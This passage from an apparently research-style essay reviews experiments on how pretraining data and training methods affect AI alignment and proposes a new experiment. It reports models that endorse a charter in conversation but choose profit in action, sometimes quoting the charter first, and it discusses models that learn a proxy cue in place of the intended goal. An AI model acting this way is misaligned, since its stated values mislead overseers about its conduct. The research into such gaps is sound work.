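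The models that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Baines and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on another model, and there the charter documents made much less difference. When the model did not write out its reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 8 percentage points over a control, compared with 34 points when training used supervised examples. When it wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but then chose profit. This gap between stated knowledge and action weakens the reply about text and interventions.

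Two other experiments changed pretraining itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text and varied the material about AI in that text. Given a scenario with one acceptable and one harmful action, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced this to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after the models received identical later training, which did not reward a proxy.

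*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small synthetic tasks with two variants of behaviour, one desired and one undesired. It trained models on the desired variant, then briefly on the undesired one in a single task. When that task was hard, the undesired behaviour spread more to other tasks, relative to its effect on the trained task, if more of the pretraining data had contained it (a ratio of about 0.37, compared with 0.20).

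These three experiments changed what the earlier data contained, not how much its sources varied. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies the diversity of pretraining sources and then checks which goal a model learns from an ambiguous reward. Such an experiment could pretrain several models on equal amounts of text. A cue would be equally reliable on average for every model, but its reliability would vary much more between sources for some models than for others. All the models would then get the same reward training, in which the cue and the goal always agree, and then a test that separates the two. Models with more variable sources should pursue the cue less if variation between sources teaches models to discount it, but all the models should behave alike if only the overall share of counterexamples matters.
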